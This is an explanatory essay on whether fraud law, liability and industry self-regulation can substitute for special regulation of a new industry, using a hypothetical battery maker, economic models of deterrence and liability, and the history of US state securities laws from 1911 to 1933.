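# Self-regulation and fraud law as alternatives to mandatory regulation of a new industry

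## The argument that a new industry needs no regulator of its own

A government can write special rules for a new industry, making firms register, apply for a licence or admit inspectors. It can also leave them under the general law that applies to every trade and let them set their own standards. Defenders of new industries usually prefer the general law. They say that the trade polices itself, which is called self-regulation, and that fraud law already covers anyone who cheats a customer. People have made this case for stock exchanges, food and drug makers, builders, internet merchants and, in the 2020s, developers of artificial intelligence.

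Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Dishonest conduct is already illegal, in a new industry as in any other.
2. Honest firms have reputations to protect, and they know their trade better than officials do.
3. Rules written for one industry cost money, change slowly and are open to capture, meaning that established firms can turn them against newcomers.
4. So a special regime adds cost without adding protection.

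Alan Greenspan, the economist who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, stated the second premise in its purest form in 1963, in the novelist Ayn Rand's newsletter. Common Dreams' *The Education of Alan Greenspan* (2008) recalls that he dismissed as a myth the idea that businessmen, if left alone, would sell unsafe drugs, fraudulent securities and shoddy buildings. "Reputation, in an unregulated economy, is a major competitive tool," he wrote. Capitalism Magazine's *Less Government Regulation and More Laissez-faire Required to Prevent Further 'Enron' Scandals* (2002) quoted the passage after the energy company Enron collapsed.

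In *Capitalising reputation*, Greenspan (2004), then still at the Federal Reserve, gave an example from nineteenth-century banking of how a good reputation makes money. Banks issued their own paper notes, which holders could exchange for coin. A bank that had always redeemed its notes at full value could put many into circulation, and because the notes paid no interest, the bank was in effect borrowing for free. A single swindle would end this free borrowing. Greenspan granted that crooked banks existed, but said they rarely outlived their first swindle.

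That concession is significant because the victims of the first swindle still lost their money, and reputation only threatens a firm that means to stay in business under the same name. According to a history by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, one of its members complained in 1926 that sellers of bogus slimming cures would vanish when located and start again elsewhere under a new name. The dispute is over products whose faults a buyer can't see, since the FTC accepts that reputation restrains sellers of some other goods. Its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) says that sellers of cheap, frequently bought and easily judged products want repeat custom and have little reason to lie, so the agency will look closely before issuing any complaint about them.

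In 2008 Greenspan told a congressional committee that he was in "shocked disbelief" that lenders' self-interest had failed to protect their shareholders. His admission was about firms misjudging their own risks rather than cheating customers, but it weakens the claim that firms know their trade best.

The Cato Institute's *Securities Markets* makes the fullest case for the third premise. It is a chapter in the libertarian think tank's handbook for Congress, written when electronic networks were starting to take business from the stock exchanges. From April 1999 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of securities markets, gave these networks two options. They could register as exchanges and accept rules meant for human brokers on a trading floor, though they had neither. Or they could register as brokers and answer to a regulator whose parent body also ran Nasdaq,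 their competitor. The New York Stock Exchange, meanwhile, was asking for a rule that would have drawn more orders to itself. Cato recommended that Congress "restrict the SEC to acting against cases of actual fraud."

This is good evidence of capture, but it also counts against self-regulation, because it shows that incumbents can capture private rules as well as public ones. The regulator with the conflict of interest was a self-regulatory body, run by the industry under powers that the law gave it.

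Cato and Greenspan both also argue that public supervision weakens the private safeguard, because customers who think the government is watching stop checking for themselves. Neither estimates the size of the effect, and Greenspan conceded that the public was "presumably" better protected on balance.

### Two halves that do different work

This argument usually combines fraud law and self-regulation, which serve different purposes. Fraud law allows the state to punish anyone who lies, after they have done so. It sets no standard of quality, so a firm may sell a poor product if it is truthful about it. Self-regulation is supposed to set that standard by establishing what counts as a sound building or a safe appliance, and who checks.

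Phillips (1988), in *The Self-Interest of Self-Regulation*, collected American examples of private checks on businesses. Underwriters Laboratories, founded by insurers, tests electrical appliances for a fee and lets those that pass carry its label. *Good Housekeeping* magazine backs its seal with a promise to replace a defective product or refund its price. A Houston builders' association lends its logo to members who pledge to follow its code of ethics. Phillips argued that honest firms gain by exposing cheats, because cheats damage the whole trade. He also conceded that many trade associations are little more than social clubs or political lobbies.

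Singleton (1999) went further in *Regulatory Obstacles to Innovation*, a paper for a White House workshop, arguing that self-regulation need not involve any outside body. Singleton held that self-regulation costs less than government rules and suits fast-changing industries, and that each company can follow its own internal standards because those with bad service will lose customers to competitors. On this view, the absence of a formal scheme does not show that a market has failed. This makes the self-regulation half of the argument hard to test, because it counts any trade as support, whether or not the trade has a working code.

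The conclusion also rests on an unstated assumption that self-regulation and fraud law together cover every serious harm a special regulator would prevent. Whether they do depends first on which harms fraud law covers.

### What counts as fraud

Suppose a firm, Northlight, sells a new kind of home battery. Its engineers discover that the battery can catch fire when charged in freezing weather. Northlight states in its brochure that the battery is safe at any temperature.

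Greenberg Traurig's *Common Law Fraudulent and Negligent Misrepresentation* (2019) lists the elements of fraud, all of which a buyer must prove to win. There must be a false statement about a past or existing fact, and the brochure contains one. The fact must be material, which roughly means that a reasonable person would care about it when deciding. Northlight must have known the statement was false, or made it without knowing whether it was true, and must have meant buyers to act on it. The buyer must have relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

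Federal criminal law requires less proof. Congress passed the mail fraud statute in 1872, and the Congressional Research Service's *Mail and Wire Fraud* describes its original target as city swindlers who used the post to cheat country people. The wire fraud statute of 1952 extended the prohibition to electronic communications, and it now covers the internet. Either crime can bring twenty years in prison. In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove materiality but not reliance or damage. Northlight's managers could therefore go to prison even if no buyer had read the brochure.

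The Court went further in May 2025, in a case that the Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains. A painting contractor won public work in Philadelphia by promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, but only passed invoices through it. The painting was satisfactory and the state lost nothing. The justices still unanimously upheld the convictions, although Justice Gorsuch worried that a babysitter who lied about a criminal record and then cared well for the children would now be a federal felon.

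The law professor Hazen notes in *Are Existing Stock Broker Standards Sufficient?* that courts have also deliberately kept the definition of "fraud" loose. A Maryland court reasoned in 1872 that an exact definition would show crafty people how to get round it. This supports the first premise, because a prosecutor needs no new statute to deal with lies in a new industry.

Britain also has a broad general offence of fraud. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, by failing to disclose information they are legally obliged to disclose, or by abusing a position of trust. The person must intend to make a gain or cause a loss, but neither has to happen.

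Consumer law in the United States covers more than fraud, but Congress took two attempts to achieve this. Section 5 of the FTC Act of 1914 banned only "unfair methods of competition". When the FTC pursued the makers of Marmola, a slimming remedy of dried thyroid and laxatives, the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1931 because nobody had shown that the advertisements hurt a competitor, and harm to the public wasn't enough. Congress added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to the ban on 21 March 1938. For the 24 years before that, a firm that misled its customers could escape the main federal law on trade practices, which is a reason for caution about how much "already illegal" covers at a given time.

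Deception in this sense means a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material. It does not have to prove that anyone was misled or that the deception was intentional. It repeated the point about intent in *International Harvester Co* (1984), a decision about farm tractors.

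| | Private fraud claim | Mail and wire fraud | FTC deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm did | False statement, or silence despite a duty to speak | Scheme to obtain money or property by deceiving | Statement, omission or practice likely to mislead |
| Materiality | Required | Required | Required, often presumed |
| Knowledge | Knowing or reckless | Intent to defraud | Not required |
| Reliance | Required | Not required | Not required |
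| Loss | Required | Not required | Not required |

### The firm that says nothing and the firm that doesn't know

Now change the story. Northlight knows about the fires, and its brochure gives the battery's price, size and capacity without a word on temperature.

Fraud law is much less certain to apply when a seller stays silent. New York Appellate Digest's *Cause of Action for Fraudulent Concealment Must Allege a Basis* (2015) reports that a New York appeals court threw out a claim of fraudulent concealment because the plaintiff had shown no duty to disclose. A seller dealing at arm's length often has no such duty. Securities law similarly distinguishes silence from half-truths. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), investors complained that a company had left out information that an SEC rule required. The Court held that they could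 not sue under the anti-fraud rule they had invoked unless the omission made one of the company's statements misleading. Patterson Belknap's *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab* repeats the Court's illustration that a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth by admitting only to having had dessert, but not by keeping quiet.

The tractor decision shows how far consumer law applies when a company fails to disclose a danger. Fuel could erupt from the tanks of International Harvester's petrol tractors if the driver opened the cap while the engine was hot. The company had built about 1.3 million of the tractors since 1939, and the FTC knew of twelve such accidents that injured someone. One person died and eleven suffered burns, many of them severe. The FTC held that the company's silence was not deceptive. It reasoned that the tractors were reasonably fit for ordinary use, and that if the law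 treated every omission as deception, advertisements would need far too many warnings, because there is no end to the facts that some buyer might care about.

But it did find the silence unfair, under the other half of Section 5. To do so, it had to show that the injury was substantial, that no benefit to consumers or competition outweighed it, and that consumers could not reasonably have avoided it. So general law can be used against a firm that stays silent, but only after a full weighing of harms and benefits. In this case, that happened four decades after the first of those tractors left the factory.

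In the last version of the story, Northlight has never tested its battery in the cold. It believes the product is sound and makes no claim about temperature.

In this case there is no fraud to prosecute. Honest belief is a complete defence to mail and wire fraud, according to the Congressional Research Service, though deliberately avoiding the truth is not. If the firm makes claims about its product, it may still be liable. According to the legal text *Fraud and Other Misrepresentation*, someone who asserts a thing while knowing they can't be sure of it is reckless, and recklessness can satisfy the knowledge requirement in a private claim. An untrue promise of safety may also count as deception, even if Northlight sincerely believed it. Neither rule covers a firm that has promised nothing and found out nothing. Tort law may make it pay for the burns afterwards, but whether that prospect is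 enough to make it test is a question of deterrence rather than fraud.

Fraud law clearly covers only one of the three Northlights, the one that lied. The one that stayed silent may or may not be liable. The one that didn't know has an incentive to stay ignorant unless reputation, a private code or the fear of a lawsuit gives it a reason to investigate.

### Between fraud law and a licence

Governments have more than two options. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are:

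1. Fraud law alone. Northlight sells at once, and a court can punish it later if it lied.
2. A private code. A trade association writes a standard for batteries and tests its members' products. A cold-weather test would expose the fault, but Northlight can decline to join.
3. Supervised self-regulation. The law makes Northlight join, and a public agency can review the association's rules and penalties.
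4. Mandatory disclosure. Northlight must publish what it knows about fires. Keeping quiet becomes an offence in itself, though not knowing does not.
5. Registration with inspection. Northlight files information with a public authority and opens its test records, so an official can find out what it knew or that it never ran the test.
6. Licensing. Nobody may sell a battery until the authority has approved it. If approval requires a cold-weather test, the fault comes out before the first sale, and makers of perfectly safe batteries wait in the same queue.

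The order is only approximate, because a strict association that every firm must join can constrain firms more than a disclosure rule that nobody enforces. Real regimes also combine different levels of regulation. Since 1934, US law has required stock exchanges to register and to police their own members, and the SEC now approves most of their rules and can impose others. Cato's proposal would leave the exchanges subject only to fraud law and whatever private safeguards competition produced.

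Codes that an industry writes because officials have threatened it with something worse are harder to classify. They look like the second rung, but Singleton counted them as disguised regulation, whose goals the government sets in advance without the formal procedures and public accountability that bind an agency when it writes a rule.

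## When penalties after the fact and private rules should work in theory

Suppose the Northlight that lied expects to earn an extra $10 million by calling its battery safe at any temperature. Whether fraud law stops it depends on how likely the authorities are to punish the lie and how large the penalty would be. The economist Gary Becker built a general theory of law enforcement on this calculation. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) argues that people break the law, whether through white-collar crime or burglary, when they expect to gain more than they would by using their time and money in other ways.

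For a firm that cares only about its average profit, the law deters when

chance of punishment × penalty > gain.

If the chance of being penalized is one in three, the total penalty, including any money the firm has to return, must exceed $30 million to deter the lie. If a court only made Northlight return its $10 million, the firm would still gain about $6.7 million on average by lying, because it would keep the money two times out of three.

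The state can raise either the chance of catching an offender or the penalty. Investigators and trials are expensive, while a bigger fine costs little more to collect than a small one. So Becker concluded that, against offenders who are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few and punish them very heavily. The economist George Stigler identified a limit to this in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974). A thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars may as well take $5,000. Similarly, a firm that already faces ruin for exaggerating its battery's capacity has nothing more to lose by hiding a fire.

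Becker also noted a common view among judges that the chance of conviction deters people more than the sentence does. Early estimates for seven serious crimes mostly supported this view, but crimes such as murder and burglary are weak evidence about companies. If companies respond in the same way, the detection rate matters more than the maximum fine.

### How much fraud comes to light

The one-in-three chance comes from research on large American companies. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined all the reported frauds in such companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who had exposed them. Investors, auditors and the SEC, the obvious candidates, exposed fewer of them than employees, journalists and industry regulators. People were more likely to come forward when they had access to information or the prospect of a reward, while concern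 for reputation seemed to motivate hardly anyone except journalists. A new industry under fraud law alone would lack one of these sources of detection, because it would have no industry regulator.

That study could count only exposed frauds. To estimate the rest, the three economists later used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001. After Enron failed, those companies had to find new auditors, and journalists and short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) searched them for another scandal.

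The economists assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and several measures of accounting manipulation from before the collapse supported this. They also assumed that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud already under way at those clients. The normal detection rate is then the rate of exposed fraud at ordinary companies divided by the rate at former Andersen clients. If investigators expose fraud at 1 in 100 ordinary companies and at 3 in 100 former Andersen clients, ordinary scrutiny finds one fraud in three. The economists' best estimate was 33 per cent, with a margin of error from 24 to 45 per cent.

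The true detection rate is lower still if the scrutiny missed some frauds, as it probably did. But the study defined "fraud" loosely, counting corrected accounts and settled lawsuits even though no court had established intent in any of them. For shareholder lawsuits alone, the estimated rate was 47 per cent at large companies and 29 per cent at smaller ones. All the companies were publicly listed and published audited accounts. A young firm with private shareholders gives outsiders much less information, so the rate in a new industry may be lower than one in three.

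### The firm that can't pay, or that nobody sues

Many harms involve no lie at all. For these the penalty after the fact is liability, the duty to pay damages to the people one has hurt. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that should decide between liability and safety rules set in advance:

- whether firms or officials know more about the risk
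- whether the firm could pay for the harm
- whether anyone would sue it
- what each system costs to run

Shavell thought that existing law broadly followed this logic, with the heaviest regulation falling on serious hazards to health and the environment.

Ability to pay is the easiest condition to put into numbers. Suppose a plant has a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would do $1 billion of harm, and a $5 million precaution would remove the danger. The expected harm is $10 million, so the precaution is worth twice what it costs. But the firm has only $200 million in assets, and no court can collect more than that. Its expected liability is 1 per cent of $200 million, or $2 million. A firm that understands the odds and lies to nobody can therefore still expect to save $3 million by skipping the precaution.

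Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it could cause more harm than its assets can cover. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, used the example of a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. The utility will spend too little on safety, and it may build a plant it would not have built if it had to bear the whole risk.

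A low chance of being sued has the same effect. People may not sue because the harm is spread thinly among them, or because nobody can trace it to its source. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the two problems into one formula. A firm's expected liability is the chance of an accident, times the chance of a lawsuit, times either the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller. For the plant above, the results are:

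| Firm's assets | Chance that victims sue | Expected liability | Does it buy the $5 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100% | $10 million | Yes |
| $1 billion | 40% | $4 million | No |
| $200 million | 100% | $2 million | No |
| $200 million | 40% | $0.8 million | No |

Courts can make up for missing lawsuits by raising damages. Under the rule in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008), if only 40 per cent of those responsible ever pay, those who do pay should owe two and a half times the harm. In this example that is $2.5 billion, which even the billion-dollar firm doesn't have, so the remedy works for moderate harms but not for catastrophes.

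Insurance is a more promising remedy, but judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy it. A fair premium for $1 billion of cover would be $10 million, and four-fifths of that would pay for losses that the $200 million firm would otherwise leave to its victims. The law could require the firm to insure. If the insurer can check whether the firm has taken the precaution, it can charge $10 million without it and almost nothing with it, so the firm will take it. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, and the firm has even less reason to be careful than if it were uninsured. Compulsory insurance therefore depends on private inspection. The law could also admit only firms with $1 billion in assets, but that would shut out every small entrant, including those whose product was well worth the risk.

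The problem is milder under negligence, the rule that courts usually apply. A firm that took reasonable care then owes nothing, whereas under strict liability it pays for any accident it causes. Suppose the firm has $600 million and the $5 million precaution only cuts the chance of an accident from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Under strict liability the firm expects to lose $6 million without the precaution and $6.2 million with it, so it skips the precaution. Under negligence the precaution frees it from liability, so it spends $5 million to avoid an expected loss of $6 million. The firm with $200 million would still skip the precaution.

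### Who knows the risk

Firms usually know their own plants better than officials do, and this is the main good argument for leaving them alone. A regulator that can't tell firms apart has to set one standard for all of them. Suppose one plant has a 1 per cent chance of the billion-dollar accident, two others each have a 0.1 per cent chance, and the regulator makes all three buy the $5 million precaution. The precaution yields a net benefit of $5 million at the dangerous plant. At each of the safer plants, the expected harm is only $1 million, so the precaution wastes $4 million. Overall, the rule does $3 million more harm than good, even though the dangerous firm would have done nothing without it.

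Sometimes the regulator knows more about a danger than the firm does, for instance because it has seen the same component fail at other companies. In an extension of the 1983 model, Shavell showed that firms that underestimate a danger take too little care even when they expect to pay for the harm it causes.

This matters for the third Northlight, which never tested its battery in the cold. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of a fault that would cost it $50 million in damages, and that it could fix the fault cheaply if it knew. The expected loss is $5 million, so a $1 million test is worth paying for. But if the company has only $5 million, its expected loss is at most $500,000, and it won't pay for the test. Liability can lead a firm to investigate its own product only if the firm has enough to lose and suspects there may be a fault.

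The last of Shavell's factors is the cost of running each system. He cites estimates that for every dollar a victim receives through a lawsuit, the parties and the courts spend another dollar or more. But those costs arise only after harm has occurred, whereas inspectors must be paid in safe years too. For this reason *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* (1994) recommends lawsuits for very unlikely events, but it recommends regulation where companies are too poor to pay. A rare catastrophe has both features, so the two rules of thumb conflict, and the choice requires comparing the actual costs and savings. For the plant with $200 million, inspection is worth having if it costs less than the $5 million that the precaution saves.

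In Shavell's model, combining general law with special rules is usually best, though defenders of new industries tend to present them as rivals. The regulator sets a lower standard than it would alone, and the fear of damages leads the more dangerous firms to take more care than the standard requires. Liability is best on its own only if victims are certain to sue and firms can pay in full. If either condition is far from met, only regulation has any effect.

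### Why firms would police one another

A trade may need some common standard even if nobody gets hurt, because buyers who can't judge quality won't pay for it. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained this with second-hand cars, a lemon being American slang for a bad one. Suppose owners value their cars at anything from nothing to $2,000, spread evenly, and buyers would value each car at 50% more than its owner does. Every car should then be sold. But if the going price is $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the better cars drop out and the average falls again. The same thing happens at any price, so the market disappears.

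Honest sellers would therefore pay for a way to prove that their goods are sound. Guarantees and brand names can do this, and so can a trade association's badge if buyers have reason to believe it. An association that never checks its members will suffer from adverse selection, because the badge is most valuable to the sellers with the most to hide and they will be the most eager to join.

Leland (1979) showed that a minimum standard sometimes improves a market of this kind. He also concluded that a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high, which benefits existing members by keeping competitors out. Metzger, in a working paper for the FTC, agreed that the lemons problem was general but found that a minimum standard might or might not be worth having. On this evidence, buyers' ignorance alone does not justify requiring a licence.

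A high standard works only if members follow it, and a shared reputation weakens each firm's incentive to do so. Suppose one firm in an industry of ten can spend $15 million to prevent a scandal that would cost the industry $100 million in lost business, shared equally. That firm would bear only $10 million of the loss, so it would save $5 million by letting the scandal happen, while the other nine would lose $90 million between them. Economists call this free-riding. The chemical industry faced a problem of this kind.

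The result depends on the number of firms. With six firms, each one's share of the loss would be nearly $17 million, and the firm would take the precaution without being required to. With seven, the share would drop to about $14 million, and it would not. Gehrig and Jost (1995), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion about industry associations. When customers can discover quality only by using the product, suppliers may well find it worthwhile to set and enforce standards, but the incentive shrinks as members become more numerous or harder to monitor.

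### Expulsion, audit and the threat of law

The association of ten can change this calculation by expelling the careless firm. If membership is worth $8 million to each firm and the association is certain to notice and act, carelessness would cost the firm $18 million in all, and it would rather spend the $15 million. If the association catches only half of such cases, the expected cost of expulsion falls to $4 million and the total to $14 million, so the firm stays careless. An outside auditor who raised the detection rate to three-quarters would bring the total to $16 million, which is enough to deter the firm. Becker's condition therefore applies to a private association just as it does to a court.

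The association may not want to uncover misconduct, however. Expelling a member loses its fees and shows the public that something was wrong, which may set off the scandal that the members fear. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, modelled a self-regulatory body that serves its members, and found that it investigates less than customers would like. When a government agency is ready to investigate as well, the body investigates more, because its members would rather face their own investigators than the state's. In the model the agency may never have to act, so an outsider can't tell from a lack of cases alone whether an agency is doing its job or neglecting it.

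Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, turned a similar idea into advice for officials. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, officials persuade and warn, and they let firms write and run their own rules. Firms that don't cooperate face fines, then prosecution, and, at the top, loss of their licence. Most firms stay near the base because they know the penalties at the top exist. Without those penalties, persuasion loses most of its force, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants self-regulation without a regulator behind it.

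The threat also has to be believable. Suppose a scandal would lead to a law costing each of the ten firms $20 million. If the careless firm is sure of this, a scandal would cost it $30 million and it takes the precaution. If it thinks the chance of a law is only one in five, the expected cost is $14 million and it doesn't. Even a believable threat gives a firm no added reason to be careful if it expects one of the other nine to cause a scandal anyway, because the law will come regardless. An association that can discipline all ten can respond to such a threat better than any single member can.

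### The case against the regulator

Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He thought it was naive to assume, as we have so far, that the regulator is honest and merely lacks information. Industries can get their way because customers free-ride, each leaving it to others to oppose the rules. Suppose a licensing rule adds $1 a year to the bills of 50 million people and the money goes to ten established firms. Each firm gains $5 million a year and will spend heavily to keep the rule, while no customer loses enough to give up an afternoon fighting it. One of Stigler's examples was the board that licensed American airlines, which had not let in a new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

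The theory fits rules that restrict entry better than rules that an industry tried and failed to stop. Stigler admitted that some regulation does burden the firms it covers, but considered such cases exceptional. Having few firms, which helps an industry police itself, also helps it lobby, so capture may be most likely in the same industries where self-regulation is most likely to work.

Milton Friedman made the best-known case against licensing in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He observed that members of an occupation, not its customers, usually demand licences, and that members then sit on the licensing boards. He argued that even in medicine, licensing had let the profession limit its numbers, so patients paid more and some went without a doctor. He proposed certification instead, in which the state vouches for those who pass a test but anyone else may still practise. That would address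 Akerlof's lemons problem, since buyers could see who had passed. It would not protect bystanders, as Friedman conceded with the example of an incompetent doctor whose patient starts an epidemic.

Honest agencies can also misjudge how much to do. Stigler complained that they don't count the costs they impose on others and can't tell when they have done enough. He noted that the FTC reported inspecting 12,625 plants in fiscal year 1966 to check the labels on furs and textiles. That count doesn't show whether the FTC should have inspected more plants or fewer.

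Powerful firms can subvert courts as well as regulators, and Glaeser and Shleifer (2003), in *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, asked which is easier. A company facing a $200 million judgment would pay almost that much for lawyers, delay or a bribed judge. A company facing a $1 million fine for a missing safety valve has far less reason to corrupt the inspector. They used this difference to explain why the United States turned from lawsuits to regulation as its corporations grew after the 1880s. In their model, lawsuits work best where the legal system is strong, and regulation works best where it is middling. Where the state is very weak, it does best to attempt neither, because firms would subvert both. Their argument favours routine inspection with modest fines over licences that decide whether a company may exist at all, because a company has much more to gain by corrupting the official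 who grants the licence.

### Conditions to check

Fraud law, liability and private rules should be enough for a new industry if the following conditions hold:

1. **Detection.** Somebody outside management can discover misconduct and has a reason to report it, and the chance of punishment times the penalty exceeds the gain.
2. **Ability to pay.** The firm's assets, or cover from an insurer who inspects, are enough to make precautions worth buying.
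3. **Lawsuits.** Victims can tell who harmed them and have enough at stake to sue.
4. **Knowledge.** Firms understand the risk better than officials would, or have good reason to investigate it.
5. **Private discipline.** The industry's own body can inspect its members, and expulsion costs a member more than it saves by cheating.
6. **A credible public threat.** Firms believe that the government will step in if the private body fails.

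If one of them fails, a special regulator may still be the worse choice. That depends on whether it would know enough to set a sensible standard, and whether the firms it supervises could influence it to serve their own interests.

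## Securities, 1911 to 1933: fraud acts against registration

Between 1911 and 1933, most American states began requiring anyone selling shares or bonds to the public to get an official's permission first. A few, including New York, relied mainly on a law against fraud, the approach investment bankers wanted every state to take. Businesses also paid private investigators to hunt swindlers, partly to show that no new regulator was necessary. In 1933 Congress took a third approach and required companies to publish the facts about what they were selling.

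### Kansas requires permission

Fraud law gave little protection to people who bought shares from distant strangers. *Blue Sky Laws*, an essay on American legal history (DRE, 2023), explains that few of them could afford to prove that a company in another state had lied, and that dealers learned to hint at riches without stating anything false. Investors could lose in court even when the fraud was obvious. *A Century Without Securities Regulation* describes a company called Seven Stars that sold shares in mines it did not own. Its investors sued together, and the U.S. Supreme Court called the company's prospectuses "a gross fraud" but upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit.

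Prosecutors did little better. Balleisen (2009), in *Private Cops on the Fraud Beat*, explains why convictions were rare. Many victims kept quiet out of embarrassment or dropped the matter in return for part of their money. When victims did complain, the police seldom had the skill to investigate a complicated scheme, and juries often protected local businessmen who brought outside money into town. Convicted swindlers usually received only a modest fine or a short sentence. In Becker's terms, both the chance of punishment and the penalty were low.

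Joseph Dolley, a small-town banker, became Kansas bank commissioner in 1909. According to the SEC Historical Society, he came to believe that Kansans were losing between $1 million and $3 million a year to securities fraud. He asked the legislature to make every seller of securities register and open its affairs to examination.

The law that Kansas passed in 1911 went further than that. A company had to file information about itself with Dolley, who could inspect its property at the company's expense. According to the Wisconsin Department of Financial Institutions' *A Brief History of Securities Regulation*, he could refuse permission to sell securities if he found the company's plans unfair or oppressive, or doubted that the investment would pay "a fair return". Selling without permission was a crime.

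This kind of approval is called merit review because the official judges the investment as well as the seller's honesty. Dolley could reject an oil company even if it truthfully told buyers that every well it had drilled was dry.

By the end of 1913, 24 more states had passed securities laws, according to Mahoney and Mei (2025) in *Measuring the Effect of Blue Sky Laws on Capital Formation*. Half of these states copied Kansas closely, and the rest required approval of each offering, licences for dealers, or both. By 1931, every state except Nevada had such a law. People called them blue-sky laws, after promoters who supposedly had nothing but blue sky to sell.

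Few states had officials who could judge an investment. In Nebraska, as DRE notes, the job went to the man who inspected rights of way for the railroad commission. Bribery scandals broke out in several states, and some administrators gave up investigating dealers and asked them for letters of reference instead.

### The bankers' alternative

The Investment Bankers Association, which represented the firms that sold new securities, objected that every investment carries risk and no official can predict which ones will pay. Its members also suspected the laws were a trade barrier. Nebraska's administrator gave them good reason to think so by saying the purpose was to obstruct sales by eastern financial houses.

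Between 1913 and 1917 the association drafted a model law to offer the states instead. The bankers based it on federal postal fraud law, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump*. The model law punished fraud in the sale of securities, which the bankers argued was enough protection. They fought a Kansas-style proposal in New York in 1913 and had the most success in states where the association had many members.

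The Martin Act, which New York passed in 1921, came closest to what they wanted. Suppose a promoter wants to sell shares in an oil field that doesn't exist. In Kansas, he would have to satisfy Dolley before the first sale. In New York, he could start selling without anyone's approval. But if the state's attorney general suspected fraud, the attorney general could demand documents and question witnesses under oath without first bringing a case. He could then ask a court for an injunction to stop the sales, and could also prosecute. The promoter's first customers would probably lose their money, but the state might stop him before he sold to more people.

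This was much stronger than ordinary fraud law. Victims didn't have to pay for the investigation, and the state could act before the promoter had finished. In 1926, in *People v. Federated Radio Corp.*, New York's highest court also allowed injunctions without proof that the seller had meant to deceive, which is one of the hardest things to prove in a fraud case.

By the 1930s the Martin Act also required some registration. In *The Relation of Federal and State Securities Laws*, written in 1937, Smith calls it a "modified" fraud law because dealers had to file statements and notices before offering securities to the public. Smith groups Delaware, Maryland and New Jersey with New York. Other states licensed dealers, approved securities or, most commonly, did both.

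### The Supreme Court allows licensing

The bankers also went to court, and at first they won. A federal judge struck down Michigan's law because it let a commission ban any security it thought unfair, with practically no limit on its discretion. Michigan and other states then rewrote their laws so that officials could refuse a security only if it was fraudulent.

The Supreme Court upheld the laws of Ohio, Michigan and South Dakota in 1917, with one justice dissenting. In the Ohio case, *Hall v. Geiger-Jones Co.*, a dealer argued that the law gave an official arbitrary power by letting him refuse a licence to anyone not of "good business repute". Justice McKenna answered that many agencies apply standards just as loose, and that a rejected dealer could ask a court to review the decision.

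In one of the three cases, McKenna also addressed whether a ban on fraud would be enough. He accepted that these laws burdened honest businesses, but wrote that a state could not keep out dishonest ones "by mere declaration" and had to set conditions and enforce them. "It costs something to be governed," he added. The decisions established that states could license dealers and screen securities, and left legislatures to decide whether doing so was worth the burden.

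Limiting officials to fraud restrained them less than the bankers had hoped. In 1922 a California court did restore a dealer's licence because the official had brought no specific charge and had not proved that the dealer said anything false. But in 1928 Minnesota's Supreme Court allowed something close to merit review. It let an official block the shares of a brickmaking company because its founders had never made bricks, on the theory that selling the shares would "operate as a fraud" on the public.

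By then the large investment banks had less to complain about, because they had persuaded legislatures to exempt many of the securities they sold, including any already listed on a stock exchange. DRE reports that by 1929 officials seemed to reject only the securities of novices and small businesses, and critics said the laws helped big companies to monopolise industry.

### A private police force

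Fraud laws need enforcement, and American businesses had begun paying for it themselves. In 1896, managers who sold goods on credit founded the National Association of Credit Men to fight dishonest borrowers. From about 1910, advertising clubs set up "vigilance committees" to investigate false advertisements. During the 1920s these committees, together with similar efforts by stockbrokers and investment bankers, grew into a national network of Better Business Bureaus.

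The organisers were open about wanting to head off regulation. In 1919 the national federation of advertising clubs warned that if an industry did not clean its own house, "the law will do it". Balleisen finds that Wall Street helped create the New York City bureau largely to deflect proposals for a Kansas-style law. The bureaus lobbied for tougher fraud penalties, and even harder against any agency that would license brokers or vet new securities. Their allies in advertising promoted a model law against false advertisements, and 43 states had passed a version of it by 1930.

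The private effort was large for its time:

- By 1926 the credit men had raised nearly $2 million for prosecutions over several years. They employed forty investigators, who handled up to 750 cases a year.
- In 1916 the forerunner of the national bureau had two employees and a budget of $15,000. By the mid-1920s, 43 local bureaus were spending almost $1 million a year between them.
- In 1930 the whole FTC had 450 employees and about $1.5 million, which also had to pay for enforcing the competition laws.

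The bureaus worked mostly by quiet persuasion. They sent paid shoppers into department stores to check that the goods matched the advertisements, and they approached offenders privately before exposing them. The Kansas City bureau said it got 670 advertisements changed in 1928. Only one or two in a hundred justified complaints went to a prosecutor. The bureaus also ran public warnings with the slogan "Before you invest, investigate" on billboards, in newspapers and on the radio.

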